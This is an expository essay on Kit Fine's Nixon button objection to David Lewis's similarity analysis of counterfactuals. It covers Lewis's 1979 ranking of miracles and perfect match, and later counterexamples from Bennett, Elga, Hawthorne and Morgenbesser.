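# Kit Fine's Nixon Button Objection to the Similarity Analysis of Counterfactuals

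## Fine's objection and what it assumes about similarity

The Nixon button objection is an argument against a leading account of counterfactuals, which are conditionals of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". David Lewis held that such a sentence is true when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A holds. In a 1975 review of Lewis's book, Kit Fine offered a counterexample: "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust". This sentence seems true. But a world where Nixon presses the button and something prevents the war seems much more similar to ours than a world where the war happens. If so, Lewis's account makes the sentence false. Lewis replied in 1979 by specifying which similarities between worlds count, and philosophers still argue about his list.

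### Lewis's truth condition

"If I had dropped this cup, it would have broken" can be true even if nobody dropped it, so something other than an actual dropping and breaking must make it true. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, recalls that for about twenty years philosophers generally looked to the laws of nature. On the kind of theory Nelson Goodman proposed, the sentence is true when the breaking follows by law from the dropping and certain other truths, though Goodman conceded that he could not fully say which ones.

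Lewis (1973), in *Counterfactuals*, instead used comparative similarity between possible worlds, as Robert Stalnaker had done a few years earlier. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, through all of time. Lewis's opening example is the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. In some possible worlds, tailless kangaroos get about on crutches, but those worlds differ from ours more than the loss of the tails requires. On this analysis, the counterfactual is true if kangaroos topple over in the worlds where they have no tails and everything else is as much like ours as that allows.

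On the similarity analysis, a counterfactual is true if and only if some world where A and C both hold is more similar to ours than any world where A holds and C does not. (If A is impossible, the counterfactual counts as true by default.) Lewis worded the condition this way because he rejected Stalnaker's assumption that there is always exactly one most similar A-world. Hájek (2025), in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, explains the two reasons for rejecting it. First, worlds can tie. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, nothing determines whether both would have been French or both Italian. Second, there may be no most similar world. Suppose a man of ordinary height were over seven feet tall. A world where he is seven feet and half an inch is closer than one where he is seven feet and an inch, one where he is seven feet and a third of an inch is closer still, and so on without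 end. When the series of ever closer A-worlds does end, Lewis's condition is equivalent to C holding in all the most similar A-worlds.

### The argument

Fine's review of Lewis's *Counterfactuals* was warm. The publisher quoted its line "This is an excellent book", and Fine reprinted the whole review thirty years later in *Modality and Tense* (2005). The objection takes up a few lines on page 452 of the original review and runs as follows.

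1. The button counterfactual is true, or one can imagine that it is.
2. There never will be a nuclear holocaust.
3. For any world where Nixon presses the button and a holocaust follows, there is a world more similar to ours where he presses it and no holocaust follows.
4. So on Lewis's analysis the button counterfactual is false.

The argument is valid. Lewis's condition requires some world where Nixon presses the button and a holocaust follows to be closer to ours than every world where he presses it and no holocaust follows. Premise 3 says that for every holocaust world, there is a closer world where he presses the button and no holocaust follows, so no holocaust world can meet the condition. This holds even if some worlds are tied for closeness or there is an endless series of ever-closer worlds. Fine wrote only that the counterfactual is "very likely" false on the analysis, presumably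 because premise 3 rests on how easily one can imagine the closer world without a holocaust.

Fine wrote only of "a change that prevents the holocaust", without describing that world. Jonathan Bennett had found the same argument independently and published it a year before Fine in *Counterfactuals and Possible Worlds* (1974), also a review of Lewis's book. In Bennett's 1984 retelling, Nixon presses the button, the current miraculously dies in the wire, and there is no war. Philosophers now often tell the story this way and credit it to Fine. The difference matters because Fine's phrase covers many possible events, from a dead wire to the erasure of every trace of the pressing, and Lewis does not treat them all alike in his reply.

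### Testing the premises

Fine needed only a possible situation in which the counterfactual is true, so it is no use objecting to premise 1 that the real Nixon had no such button, or that some general would have refused the order. Lewis supplied such a situation by stipulating that the button works an automatic command system and that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. Bennett likewise supposed wiring that makes the war inevitable. Given these stipulations, a world where Nixon presses the button and no war follows has to contain some further departure from ours. If the machinery instead had a loose connection, the button could fail in the ordinary course of things.

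Premise 2 is needed because a possible world includes its whole history, future as well as past. If a nuclear war is coming anyway, a world that has one in the 1970s differs less from ours than it would if no war were coming. Whether the premise is true of our own future matters little, because an analysis of counterfactuals should give the right answer in a peaceful world even if ours is not one.

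That leaves premise 3, which one might reject by disqualifying the world where the current dies because it contains a miracle, an event in one world that breaks the laws of another. Bennett pointed out that a ban on miracles would deal with the button, because among the worlds where Nixon presses it and our laws hold without exception, those with a war would not have to compete with worlds where the current dies. Lewis, however, had already argued in 1973 that the most similar worlds sometimes contain miracles. Under determinism, two worlds that obey the same laws are exactly alike at all times or at none, so a world where Nixon presses the button and our laws hold throughout must differ from ours at every earlier moment. Lewis thought it plausible that a small local breach of law is a lesser difference than that. But anyone who allows a miracle to start the pressing needs a further argument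 to rule out a second miracle that kills the current.

One might instead deny that the world without the war is more similar to ours, but this clearly misdescribes how people ordinarily compare things. In the kind of judgement that Bennett says he and Fine relied on, someone is presented with two worlds and must say which is more like ours, without being allowed to ask why the question has come up. Asked about offhand similarity in this way, hardly anyone would pick the world with millions of dead. Hájek, writing fifty years later, thinks Fine is "surely right" about this.

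Bennett noted that the problem extends beyond nuclear war to every counterfactual whose consequent would have made an enormous difference to the world. Hájek gives an example that involves no catastrophe and no miracle after the antecedent. You make a long journey to an appointment and arrive a minute early. Getting lost briefly and slightly would have changed things least, so offhand similarity makes it true that if you had got lost, you would have arrived on time. But the route may have had a turning that was easy to miss, and missing it would have caused a long delay. In that case, the likely ways of getting lost would have made you late, and the counterfactual is not true. Hájek's diagnosis is that offhand similarity favours outcomes close to the actual one, however improbable they are once the antecedent holds.

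Hájek also asks why anyone would have expected similarity to be relevant. Many counterfactuals are, in effect, predictions from an imagined starting point, and nobody thinks a prediction about tomorrow is true because tomorrow will resemble today as much as possible. The question is fair, but it counts more against offhand similarity than against Lewis's considered view, since a similarity relation could give great weight to the past and the laws and very little to how events turn out.

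### Two relations of similarity

Lewis accepted premise 3 for offhand similarity and denied it for the relation that fixes the truth of counterfactuals. This could look like an escape invented for the occasion. He had a general argument for the distinction, however, which he credited to two other philosophers, Tichý and Hall. Let A be "Nixon pressed the button" and let B be "the current died in the wire". Now take two sentences:

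- If A had been the case, the world would be very different from how it is.
- If A and B had both been the case, the world would not be very different from how it is.

Both sentences seem true. Suppose that a single relation of similarity determines both which worlds are closest in the analysis and which worlds are "very different" from ours. If the sentence about A and B together is true, there is a world where both hold that is not very different from ours. If the sentence about A alone is true, the A-worlds most similar to ours are all very different from it. Since the first world is also an A-world, it would have to be less similar to ours than worlds that are very different from ours, which is impossible on a single scale. So either one of the two sentences is false, or the analysis measures closeness on a different scale from the one that determines which worlds are "very different".

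This is close to Fine's own argument without the holocaust, and a critic can draw the opposite conclusion from it. Someone who never believed the similarity analysis will accept both sentences and conclude that similarity does not determine the truth of counterfactuals at all. But Tichý and Hall's argument does give Lewis a reason for the distinction that does not depend on dealing with one awkward verdict, because anyone who holds the analysis and accepts pairs of sentences like these is already committed to a similarity relation other than the offhand one.

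People use more than one scale of similarity in ordinary life. A surveyor and a painter may disagree about which two houses on a street are most alike without either being mistaken, because they weigh roof timbers and colour differently. On Lewis's view, a counterfactual requires its own weighting, which someone asked out of the blue to compare two worlds has no reason to use.

### Is it still the same theory?

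Some philosophers complained that this reply saves the analysis by leaving it without content, because no counterexample is possible if the relevant similarity is whatever relation gives counterfactuals the right truth values. A milder complaint is that Lewis replaced the theory Fine refuted with a new one without saying so.

The 1973 book gives some support to the milder complaint. In its opening pages, Lewis hopes to rest the analysis on a "familiar" parameter that we would be stuck with in any case, which he identifies as comparative similarity. Bennett reports that later in the book Lewis appeals to the everyday notion of similarity that we apply to faces, houses and towns. Fine and Bennett could therefore reasonably take him at his word. But Lewis also says in the opening pages that the parameter is "fixed only within rough limits" on any occasion of speech, which hardly fits the idea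 that a single unprompted impression settles every case.

After Lewis explained the point to him, Bennett wrote that he and Fine had exaggerated how far the theory relied on ordinary judgements of similarity. On this account, Lewis invoked the everyday notion to defend similarity as such against philosophers who thought that judgements of overall likeness are never any use, because the respects of comparison are too many and too hard to weigh against each other. (Hájek quotes Goodman calling similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack".) Lewis had not promised that offhand impressions would yield the right truth values. If that is so, the 1973 analysis is a framework with one part left open, which the 1979 paper fills in.

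Bennett also denied that the theory was now trivial, and his concession carries some weight because he was one of the two people who had made the objection. He called it "a substantive hypothesis" that some relation will make the analysis work and that this relation deserves to be called overall similarity. Either part could be false, since there might be no such relation, or the only one that fits the agreed cases might be so gerrymandered that "similarity" is the wrong word for it. Bennett proposed to find out by describing the relation in detail and checking whether it gives uncontroversial counterfactuals their accepted truth values.

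Hájek argues that the similarity hypothesis predicts no truth values until someone specifies the ordering of worlds. Until then, it gains no support from the cases we agree about and doesn't help with the ones we don't. A defender can point out that the analysis still yields a logic, which rightly blocks the inference from "if A, then C" to "if A and B, then C". But Hájek shows that similarity contributes nothing to this result, because the inference also fails if we order worlds by size, beauty or dissimilarity to ours and look only at the top of the order.

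Hájek rejects the defence that an account of "would" need do no more than the standard account of "and". On that account, "A and B" is true when A is true and B is true, and nobody complains that this leaves us to find out which conjunctions are true. Hájek answers that we understand "A is true and B is true" independently, but we have no such understanding of an ordering when all we know about it is that it is not the one we would have guessed. This seems right, and it fits with what Bennett says. The further Lewis moves from offhand similarity, the more fully he has to describe the relation he means. The method also has a problem. If we use the button counterfactual to help pick out the relation, the fact that the relation makes that counterfactual true is no evidence in its favour. The evidence has to come from counterfactuals that we did not use to choose the relation.

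Fine's review also raised a problem about disjunctive antecedents, which no choice of ordering will solve if Hájek is right. "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" sounds false, but the similarity analysis makes it true if the closest worlds where we are in either city are ones where we are in Rome. Lewis (1977), in *Possible-World Semantics for Counterfactual Logics*, credits Fine with the first discussion of such antecedents in print, though according to Ellis, Jackson and Pargetter, Fine thought the difficulty "minor". By 2012 he had rejected possible-worlds accounts altogether. As Embry (2014) explains in *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?*, Fine argued that these accounts allow logically equivalent antecedents to replace one another, and that this conflicts with other highly intuitive principles of counterfactual reasoning.

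## Lewis's 1979 reply: which likenesses count

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) treats Fine's objection as part of a larger problem. If Nixon had pressed the button, the next day would have been very different, but the day before would have been the same. Most everyday counterfactuals about particular events follow this pattern, and Lewis wanted a similarity relation that would account for it and also make it true that pressing the button would have led to a nuclear holocaust.

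People do sometimes backtrack, reasoning from a supposed change in the present to a difference in the past. Lewis borrows an example from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis accepts that such reasoning can be correct once someone has steered the conversation towards it, but the effect soon wears off. If asked whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask, most people will again say no, because Jack would refuse anyway. Lewis's ranking is meant for this ordinary reading of counterfactuals, on which backtracking is a mistake.

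### Holding the past fixed by definition

The quickest way to get the button case right is to build the direction of time into the truth condition. Lewis states a version of this idea, close to one Frank Jackson had proposed, as Analysis 1. If A is about a particular time, the counterfactual "if A, then it would be that C" is true if C holds in every world that meets four conditions. A is true there, the world matches ours exactly until shortly before that time, it differs from ours no more than A requires during a brief transition, and it obeys our laws from then on. If the button works, a nuclear holocaust follows Nixon's pressing it in all these worlds, so Analysis 1 makes Fine's counterfactual true.

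The transition from actual history to the button press avoids absurd jumps. Kment's (2006) *Counterfactuals and Explanation* puts Nixon on the second floor and the button on the first. If Nixon had pressed it, he would first have come down by the stairs or the lift, so the relevant worlds must diverge from our history early enough for him to get there.

Lewis calls Analysis 1 "an instructive error". It applies only to antecedents about a particular time, which leaves out "if kangaroos had no tails" and "if gravity went by the inverse cube of distance". It also rules out by definition any dependence of the more distant past on the present. Kment imagines a time machine with a dial. A traveller sets the dial to 1600 and arrives in 1600. It seems right to say that if the dial had been at 1500, the traveller would have arrived in 1500. Such a machine may be impossible, but the meaning of "if"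 is not a good reason to think so. Dorr (2006), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, mentions the further complaint that Analysis 1 doesn't explain why we have this concept and not one with past and future swapped.

Lewis still wanted his theory to agree with Analysis 1 wherever that analysis works, as it does for most everyday counterfactuals. So he needed a similarity relation that doesn't refer to earlier and later but still ranks the worlds of Analysis 1 closest.

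### Four worlds where Nixon presses the button

Lewis assumes determinism for the sake of argument, because he thinks that chance does not explain the difference between past and future. Two worlds that obey the same deterministic laws are exactly alike either at all times or at none, so they cannot share a past and then diverge, or start out different and become the same. For either to happen, one world must contain a miracle relative to the other, which is an event that breaks the other world's laws. This event breaks no law of the world where it happens, because a law has no exceptions in the world where it is a law.

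Lewis starts from a world he calls w0, which may or may not be ours. Its laws are deterministic, the button and the automatic command system work perfectly, Nixon does not press the button at time t, and there is never a nuclear holocaust. Lewis sets aside worlds where Nixon presses the button and the rockets turn out to be full of confetti, since they differ from w0 for no good reason. He takes four other kinds of world seriously and describes an example of each.

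World w1 matches w0 in every detail until shortly before t. Then a small miracle occurs, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain. He presses the button, the laws of w0 hold from then on, and the holocaust follows. Analysis 1 picks out worlds of this kind.

In w2, Nixon presses the button without a miracle, in accordance with the laws of w0. Because those laws are deterministic, w2 differs from w0 at all times, even in the remote past.

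The world w3 begins like w1, but soon after t a second small miracle makes the signal vanish on its way to the rockets. There is no war, but pressing the button has left traces. Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and the click is on tape. He is trembling, there is less gin in the bottle, and the wire is slightly warm. Light waves carrying the image of his finger on the button have gone out of the window and are heading into space.

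The world w4 also begins like w1, but a second miracle removes every trace. The signal and the fingerprints vanish, Nixon's memories change, and innocent noises replace the click on the tape. The light waves lose their images, and the wire cools without warming anything around it. Soon after t, w4 matches w0 exactly again, and the match lasts for ever. Making a current vanish from a wire is quite unlike rearranging the magnetised grains on a tape, and each of the other traces also needs its own breach of law. Erasing them all therefore takes a big miracle, made of very many small ones of different kinds.

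To make the button counterfactual true, w1 has to be closer to w0 than w3 and w4 are, and to prevent backtracking it has to be closer than w2. Lewis concludes that the similarity relation must have these priorities, in this order:

1. Avoid big miracles.
2. Make the region of perfect match, where two worlds are exactly alike in every detail, as large as possible.
3. Avoid small miracles.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate likeness, even in matters that people care about greatly.

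On the simplest reading, a lower priority matters only when two worlds tie on all the higher ones.

| Rival to w1 | Where the rival does better | Why w1 is closer to w0 |
|---|---|---|
| w2: no miracle, a different past throughout | It has no miracle, and w1 has a small one (priority 3) | Priority 2: w1 matches w0 perfectly until shortly before t, and w2 never does |
| w3: a second small miracle stops the signal, traces remain | Events after t are much more like those in w0 (priority 4) | Priority 3: w3 has two small miracles and w1 has one |
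| w4: a big miracle removes every trace | Perfect match resumes soon after t and lasts for ever (priority 2) | Priority 1: w4 has a big miracle and w1 does not |

The verdict on w3 depends on w3 and w1 being tied for perfect match, which may seem odd since only one of them has a war. Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, explains that even the movement of Nixon's finger slightly changes the pull of gravity in China. So plausibly neither w3 nor w1 matches w0 exactly anywhere that the effects of the first miracle can reach.

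Lewis admits that it is not intuitively obvious that perfect match should count for so much more than approximate match. His defence is that some likenesses have no weight at all in a given comparison. The ratio of vowels to consonants, for example, does not count when people ask how similar Wittgenstein's philosophical writings are to Heidegger's. He also doubts that w3 would stay close to w0. Nixon's memoirs might be more sanctimonious in w3, and a few of their millions of readers might then make different decisions at crucial moments. Lewis rightly does not rest his case on this doubt, because even if the differences did grow, w3 would be spared the war, and anyone asked offhand would still call it the more similar world.

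### Banning miracles

A ban on miracles would also make the button counterfactual true, so Bennett asks why the closest worlds should contain any. If avoiding miracles of every size came first and likeness of every kind came second, the closest worlds would be lawful ones such as w2, rather than w1, w3 or w4.

Lewis had already answered in 1979 that the past of w2 differs from that of w0, and that nothing guarantees the differences become negligible further back. Small differences tend to produce bigger ones, so he found it hard to imagine two deterministic worlds like ours staying only slightly different for long. If lawful worlds were the closest, backtracking would be unlimited, and counterfactuals would be useless because we know far too little to work out which of them would be true.

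Lewis took the point about uselessness from Bennett's 1974 review, but Bennett withdrew his argument for it in 1984. He had assumed that someone who reasons backwards by the laws may also use facts about the actual past. Doing both does lead to trouble, but nobody has to. In his new theory, we find the lawful worlds closest to ours at the time of the antecedent, then work out the rest of their history in both directions without using facts about other times. Jim and Jack are then no longer a problem, because if Jim asked for help today, and today were otherwise as much like the actual today as possible, one of the two men would probably be misremembering yesterday.

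Pruss has a counterexample to this theory. An egg has fallen and smashed. Suppose the largest piece of shell were a quarter of an inch from where it actually lies. On Bennett's theory, the closest world has that piece in a different place and everything else where it is, and its past is whatever the laws then require. If the actual events ran backwards, the heat, sound and bits of shell would come together in just the right way to form an egg, but with one piece out of place they would not. The theory therefore implies that if the piece had been a quarter of an inch away, it would not have come from an egg. In a note added in 2011, Bennett calls the theory "certainly false".

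Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, offers a better way to ban miracles. He argues that a lawful world can have a past that differs from ours only in negligible microscopic respects. In our best deterministic theories, the later states of the world depend continuously on its initial state. So if the past is finite, a lawful world whose initial state is close enough to ours will stay as close to ours as we like, for as long as we like. Lewis saw the growth of small differences as an obstacle, but here it helps, because differences too small to notice before t can quickly lead to different events afterwards. Dorr thinks that for each number on a roulette wheel, there are lawful worlds that stay very close to ours until someone spins the wheel, and in which the ball then lands on that number. The same should hold for the firing of Nixon's neurons. A comet hitting Washington yesterday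 is harder to arrange, since the comet would have to have been off its actual course for weeks or even years.

If this is right, a ban on miracles does not lead to unlimited backtracking in any sense that matters for the button, and Lewis loses his main reason for ranking w1 closer than every lawful world. But Dorr's argument also weakens the ban as a reply to Fine. Dorr accepts that the laws permit freak events, such as all the air in a room gathering in one corner, so presumably they also permit one that stops the signal in the wire. Then there are peaceful worlds where Nixon presses the button and no miracle occurs, and anyone who bans miracles still has to explain why those worlds are not closer than the ones with a holocaust.

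### Why the past comes out fixed

The four priorities do not distinguish earlier from later times. Pruss, who thinks that Lewis "rigged" them to give the right answer to Fine, agrees, and says that getting an asymmetry out of them would be "an impressive feat". In a reversed counterpart of w1, the past would differ from that of w0 all the way back, Nixon would press the button, and a small miracle would then bring the world into perfect match with w0 for the rest of time. The ranking would place such a world at least as high as w1, so it would no longer be true that the past would have been the same if Nixon had pressed the button.

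Lewis replies that there is no such world, because converging on w0 takes a big miracle, although diverging from it takes only a small one. Within moments of the pressing, w3 and w4 contain fingerprints on the button, a click on the tape and light on its way into space. For a world to match w0 exactly after t, all these traces would have to be removed at once, and no small, local event could do that.

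Lewis explains this by what he calls overdetermination. A determinant of a fact at a given time is a minimal set of conditions at that time which, given the laws, guarantees the fact. Under determinism, every fact has at least one determinant at every time, past or future. Few facts have more than one or two at any earlier time. The stock example of a fact with two is the death of a victim whose heart is pierced by two bullets at the same moment. But Lewis finds it plausible that almost everything that happens has very many determinants at later times, because it leaves so many traces, and many separate combinations of these traces could not lawfully have arisen without it. He cites Karl Popper's observation that when a wave spreads out from a point, countless tiny samples of it each determine what happened at the source. The laws equally allow a wave to contract to a point from infinity,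 but this never happens.

A miracle has to break the link between a fact and each of its determinants. Only a few links connect earlier conditions to Nixon's not pressing the button, so a world where he presses it can diverge from w0 by a miracle that breaks those few. An enormous number of links connect later conditions to the same fact, and a miracle would have to break them all for the world to converge on w0 afterwards.

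This is also how Lewis explains the common idea that the past is fixed and the future open. He means that if we acted differently now, the future would be different but the past would be the same. The asymmetry is not a necessary truth. In a world that contains a single atom, converging should be as easy as diverging, and Lewis accepts that the past would not be fixed there. He regrets that he could not connect any of this with the increase of entropy.

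On Lewis's analysis, the past is not completely independent of the present, even in our world. Bennett points out that if Adlai Stevenson had been President in February 1953, he would have won the election the previous November. A small miracle cannot put a defeated candidate in the White House overnight, so the closest worlds where Stevenson is President must diverge from ours months before February. Bennett concludes that Lewis has not explained the ordinary belief that the past does not depend on the present at all. Pruss answers that a partial explanation is "nothing to scoff at", which seems fair. In the button case, the gap between the divergence and the press need last only as long as Nixon takes to reach the button.

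Bennett also found a case in which a small miracle does produce convergence. If we start from the state of w1 just after the extra neurons have fired, and work out what must have come before it if the laws of w0 were never broken, we get a lawful world of the same kind as w2. This world, known as a Bennett world, has a different past from w1 but is exactly like w1 from that moment on. Because it has the same laws as w0, the firing of the neurons in w1 is a small miracle relative to both worlds, but it makes w1 converge with the Bennett world.

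Bennett thought this was no problem for Lewis, who needs convergence to be hard only for worlds like w0. Lewis agreed, and gave his reasons in Postscript C to the 1986 reprint of his paper. A Bennett world lacks the normal pattern of traces. After the convergence it contains everything that w1 contains, including the photographs, fossils and memories that w1 inherited from the past it shares with w0. But the Bennett world never had that past, so its apparent traces are misleading on a huge scale, and it lacks the overdetermination that makes it so hard to converge on w0. This is a good answer, but it shows how much Lewis's explanation depends on the traces, because w0 and the Bennett world have the same laws, and so the laws alone cannot explain why it takes a big miracle to converge on w0.

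### Fitting the ranking to the verdict

Hájek complains that Lewis's priorities, which the Nixon case largely motivated, seem "strangely disunified", and that they do not appear where philosophers use similarity for other purposes, such as saying how close a false theory is to the truth. Lewis openly worked backwards. He thinks we should use the counterfactuals we already know to be true or false to find the similarity relation, and then test the analysis and the relation together. This is not suspicious in itself, since linguists also infer rules of grammar from sentences that speakers accept and then check the rules against other sentences.

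But the known cases need to single out this ranking, and the button case does not. Bennett showed that a simpler ranking that puts all miracles first was enough for the button case as he described it. Hájek notes that Lewis's comparison of w1 with w2 shows only that "a lot of" perfect match is worth a small miracle, whereas priority 2 is to maximise perfect match. The fixed past is not an independent success either, since Lewis put w1 ahead of w2 to avoid backtracking.

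Lewis's ranking does not mention time's direction, so it holds the past fixed only if, as Lewis claims, events leave traces that only a big miracle could remove. He could be wrong about that. Suppose that Nixon pressed the button and a small miracle then brought the world back into perfect match with w0. That world would have no big miracle and far more perfect match than w1, so it would be closer to w0 by Lewis's ranking. It would contain no holocaust, so Fine's objection would succeed.

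## Cases that test Lewis's ranking, and proposed repairs

### A button whose traces stay in a box

Lewis's ranking makes the button counterfactual true only if traces of the pressing spread too far for a small miracle to erase them, but the traces need not spread that far for every button. Wasserman (2006) re-examined Lewis's reply to Fine in *The future similarity objection revisited*, and Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, credits a draft of that paper with the following case. A world much like w0 also contains a sealed box with a beetle and a button inside. A wire runs from the button to the bomb, and only through that wire can anything in the box affect the outside world. The beetle never bumps the button, there is no holocaust, and shortly afterwards the box vanishes without residue.

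It seems true that if the beetle had bumped the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Lewis's ranking makes this false. In one possible world, a small miracle makes the beetle bump the button and another stops the signal just as it leaves the box. The bump leaves traces only inside the box, and they disappear with it. From then on, this world matches the original exactly. The world with the holocaust has one fewer small miracle, but it lacks this perfect match, which Lewis ranks above avoiding a small miracle.

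Schaffer expects that Lewis would have called the case too far-fetched to count. Lewis held that ordinary thought assumes events leave traces everywhere, and that our intuitions are unreliable about examples that conflict with such assumptions. Physics gives this reply some support, because no box blocks gravity, and what Pruss says about Nixon's finger applies to a beetle's leg too. Schaffer doubts that ordinary thought assumes anything so sophisticated, and finds the case clear enough to judge. He seems to be right, because the wire runs to the bomb in any case, and whether the bump's other effects escape the box has no bearing on what the signal would have done.

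### An egg that nobody cracked

Wasserman's case depends on an invented world where traces do not spread, but Elga uses an everyday example in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg onto a hot frying pan, and by 8:05 it is cooked. If she had not cracked it, there would have been no cooked egg on the pan at 8:05. For Lewis to get this right, the closest worlds without the cracking must share our past and not our future. By Lewis's reasoning about traces, a world with our future but no cracking needs a big miracle to produce Gretta's memories, the egg on the pan and perhaps a neighbour's video, but Elga shows that a small miracle is enough.

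Elga assumes Newtonian mechanics, in which the positions and momenta of all the particles at one time fix the world's entire past and future. If we start from the state at 8:05 and run the laws backwards, the egg uncooks and returns to its shell. We can see how fragile this process is by reversing the velocity of every particle at 8:05 and running the laws forwards, which takes the particles back through the same positions. Heat flows from the egg back into the pan. Vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on the egg, squeeze it into a round shape and throw it up into the shell.

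No law forbids this, but it requires an extremely exact arrangement of molecules. Physicists represent each possible state of the world as a point in phase space. Among the points with the same temperatures, pressures and other large-scale features as the reversed state, nearly all, measured by volume, are states in which the egg just sits on the pan and cools. The states in which it jumps into its shell take up a tiny part of the volume, scattered in specks and thin strands. So in almost every state near the reversed one, the egg stays put, and Elga argues that some of these states differ from it only in the positions of a few molecules in the pan. Those molecules knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads through the pan and the air, and the converging waves never form.

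If we take the actual state at 8:05, move the same few molecules, and run the laws backwards, the egg stays on the pan instead of rising into its shell. The further back we look, the colder and eventually the more rotten it is. In the normal order of time, a puddle of slime formed on the pan long ago, unrotted into an egg, warmed up, and by 8:05 looked freshly cooked. Gretta never cracked it. At 8:05 a small miracle moves the few molecules to where they actually are, and everything afterwards happens exactly as in our world.

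This world has one small miracle and matches our whole future perfectly. In the world Lewis needs, a few extra neurons fire and Gretta puts the egg back in the fridge. That world also has one small miracle, and it matches our past perfectly. The ranking gives no general reason to put the second world first, so the counterfactual about the egg is not true on Lewis's account.

Lewis wrongly assumed that a world without the cracking would contain no traces of one until a miracle produced them. In Elga's world the traces exist before 8:05, and they are all false. Gretta's memories and the neighbour's video came about in the same way as the egg, through what looks like improbable coordination among huge numbers of particles. So the traces of an event and the laws do not together guarantee that the event happened, and the overdetermination that Lewis relied on is missing. His answer about the Bennett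 world does not help, because that case involved convergence on a world full of misleading traces, whereas Elga's world converges on ours.

Pruss accepts Elga's egg counterexample but calls it a special case, because its antecedent says that an event did not occur. Fine's antecedent says that one did. Running a slightly altered state backwards tends to produce slime and decay, and would produce a president with his finger on a button only by a strange accident. The egg case therefore does not make Fine's own sentence false. But suppose that Nixon had pressed the button and the war had followed. The same reasoning would then threaten "if he had not pressed it, there would have been no war", which is just as obvious as Fine's sentence. According to Schaffer, Lewis acknowledged Elga's case and considered revisions, but apparently never settled on one.

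### The button in a world of chance

Lewis made w0 deterministic, although he believed that our own world is not. Suppose instead that the signal in Nixon's wire has some chance of fizzling out. Then perhaps it is too strong to say that there would have been a holocaust if Nixon had pressed the button, but it seems clear that there might have been. A signal that fizzles by chance breaks no law, and neither does the disappearance of every fingerprint, sound and memory, if each has some minute chance of disappearing. The ranking therefore makes even the weaker claim false, because there are worlds where Nixon presses the button and perfect match resumes without a miracle.

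The problem affects almost every counterfactual. Williams (2007), in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, imagines someone who walks along a cliff one day and plays football the next. Lewis's 1979 ranking implies that if this person had jumped off the cliff, they would still have played football the next day.

In a 1986 postscript, Lewis responded by counting quasi-miracles against a world's similarity to the actual world. A quasi-miracle is a lawful run of chance outcomes so remarkable that they seem coordinated. Improbability alone is not enough, since every exact sequence of a million fair coin tosses is equally improbable. A perfect cover-up of Nixon's deed by chance would qualify.

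The verdict is less clear when only the signal fizzles and the other traces remain. Schaffer takes Lewis to treat this as a small quasi-miracle. But if such signals fail one time in ten, a failure is unremarkable. The peaceful world then ties with the holocaust world on the first three priorities, so their ranking depends on whether the fourth, approximate likeness, has any weight. If it has none, the two worlds are equally close and there might have been a holocaust. If it has any, the peaceful world is closer and Fine's objection applies again.

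Hawthorne (2005), in *Chance and counterfactuals*, attacked quasi-miracles directly. In Schaffer's version of the case, Fred, a compulsive coin flipper, is about to flip a coin a million times when lightning kills him. It seems true that if the lightning had missed him, he might have flipped all tails, since the chance of that is 1 in 2 to the power of 1,000,000, which is not zero. But a million tails in a row would be a quasi-miracle, so on Lewis's account the closest worlds are ones where Fred gets some nondescript sequence, and Lewis has to say that Fred would not have flipped all tails. Yet "all heads or all tails" is twice as likely as any particular nondescript sequence, and Lewis allows that Fred might have flipped one of those.

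Lewis answers that "might" has two readings. On the first, "if A, it might have been that C" just denies that if A had been the case, C would not have been. On the second, it means that if A had been the case, C would have been possible. Fred might have flipped all tails on the second reading, because all tails has a chance of coming up in the closest worlds, although it doesn't come up. Schaffer sees no linguistic evidence for the ambiguity, and adds that Lewis is still committed to "Fred would not have flipped all tails". That commitment is not obviously a fault, since Williams points out that Lewis and Hawthorne agree that people ordinarily count such sentences as true.

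Another of Hawthorne's cases is harder to answer. It involves so many coins that, if someone flipped each of them a million times, at least one would very probably land heads every time. For any particular coin, a million heads would be a quasi-miracle, so Lewis has to say that this coin would not land heads every time. His logic lets us join the consequents of counterfactuals that share an antecedent, so it follows that none of the coins would land heads every time, which is absurd. Williams concludes that Lewis cannot escape this, and replaces quasi-miracles with atypical outcomes, which are outcomes that are not random, in an objective mathematical sense, given the chances the laws assign. Hájek objects that a similar argument defeats the replacement. If we divide the universe into small regions and nothing atypical would happen in any one of them, then nothing atypical would happen anywhere,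 and that would itself be very atypical.

### Morgenbesser's coin

Sidney Morgenbesser's case also involves chance, but nothing remarkable happens in it. An indeterministic coin is in the air, and Lucky bets on heads. The coin lands tails, and Lucky loses. Most people immediately agree that if Lucky had bet on tails, he would have won.

Lewis's first three priorities do not give this result. Once Lucky's bet is different, there is no longer a perfect match in the region the bet affects, and the coin can land either way without a miracle. Only approximate likeness could favour the worlds where it still lands tails. Lewis mentions the case when he says that such likeness has "little or no importance". Examples from Tichý and Jackson seemed to require giving it no weight, but Morgenbesser's seemed to require giving it some, and Lewis wrote that he would like to know why.

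Giving the fourth priority some weight does not help. If the coin lands tails, the world matches ours in how the coin fell, and if it lands heads, the world matches ours in that Lucky loses. Schaffer points out that either likeness might matter more to the rest of history, since Lucky's winning or losing might inspire Nixon to press the button. Morgenbesser's result follows only if the fourth priority counts the fall of the coin and ignores the loss of the bet, and Lewis does not say that it does.

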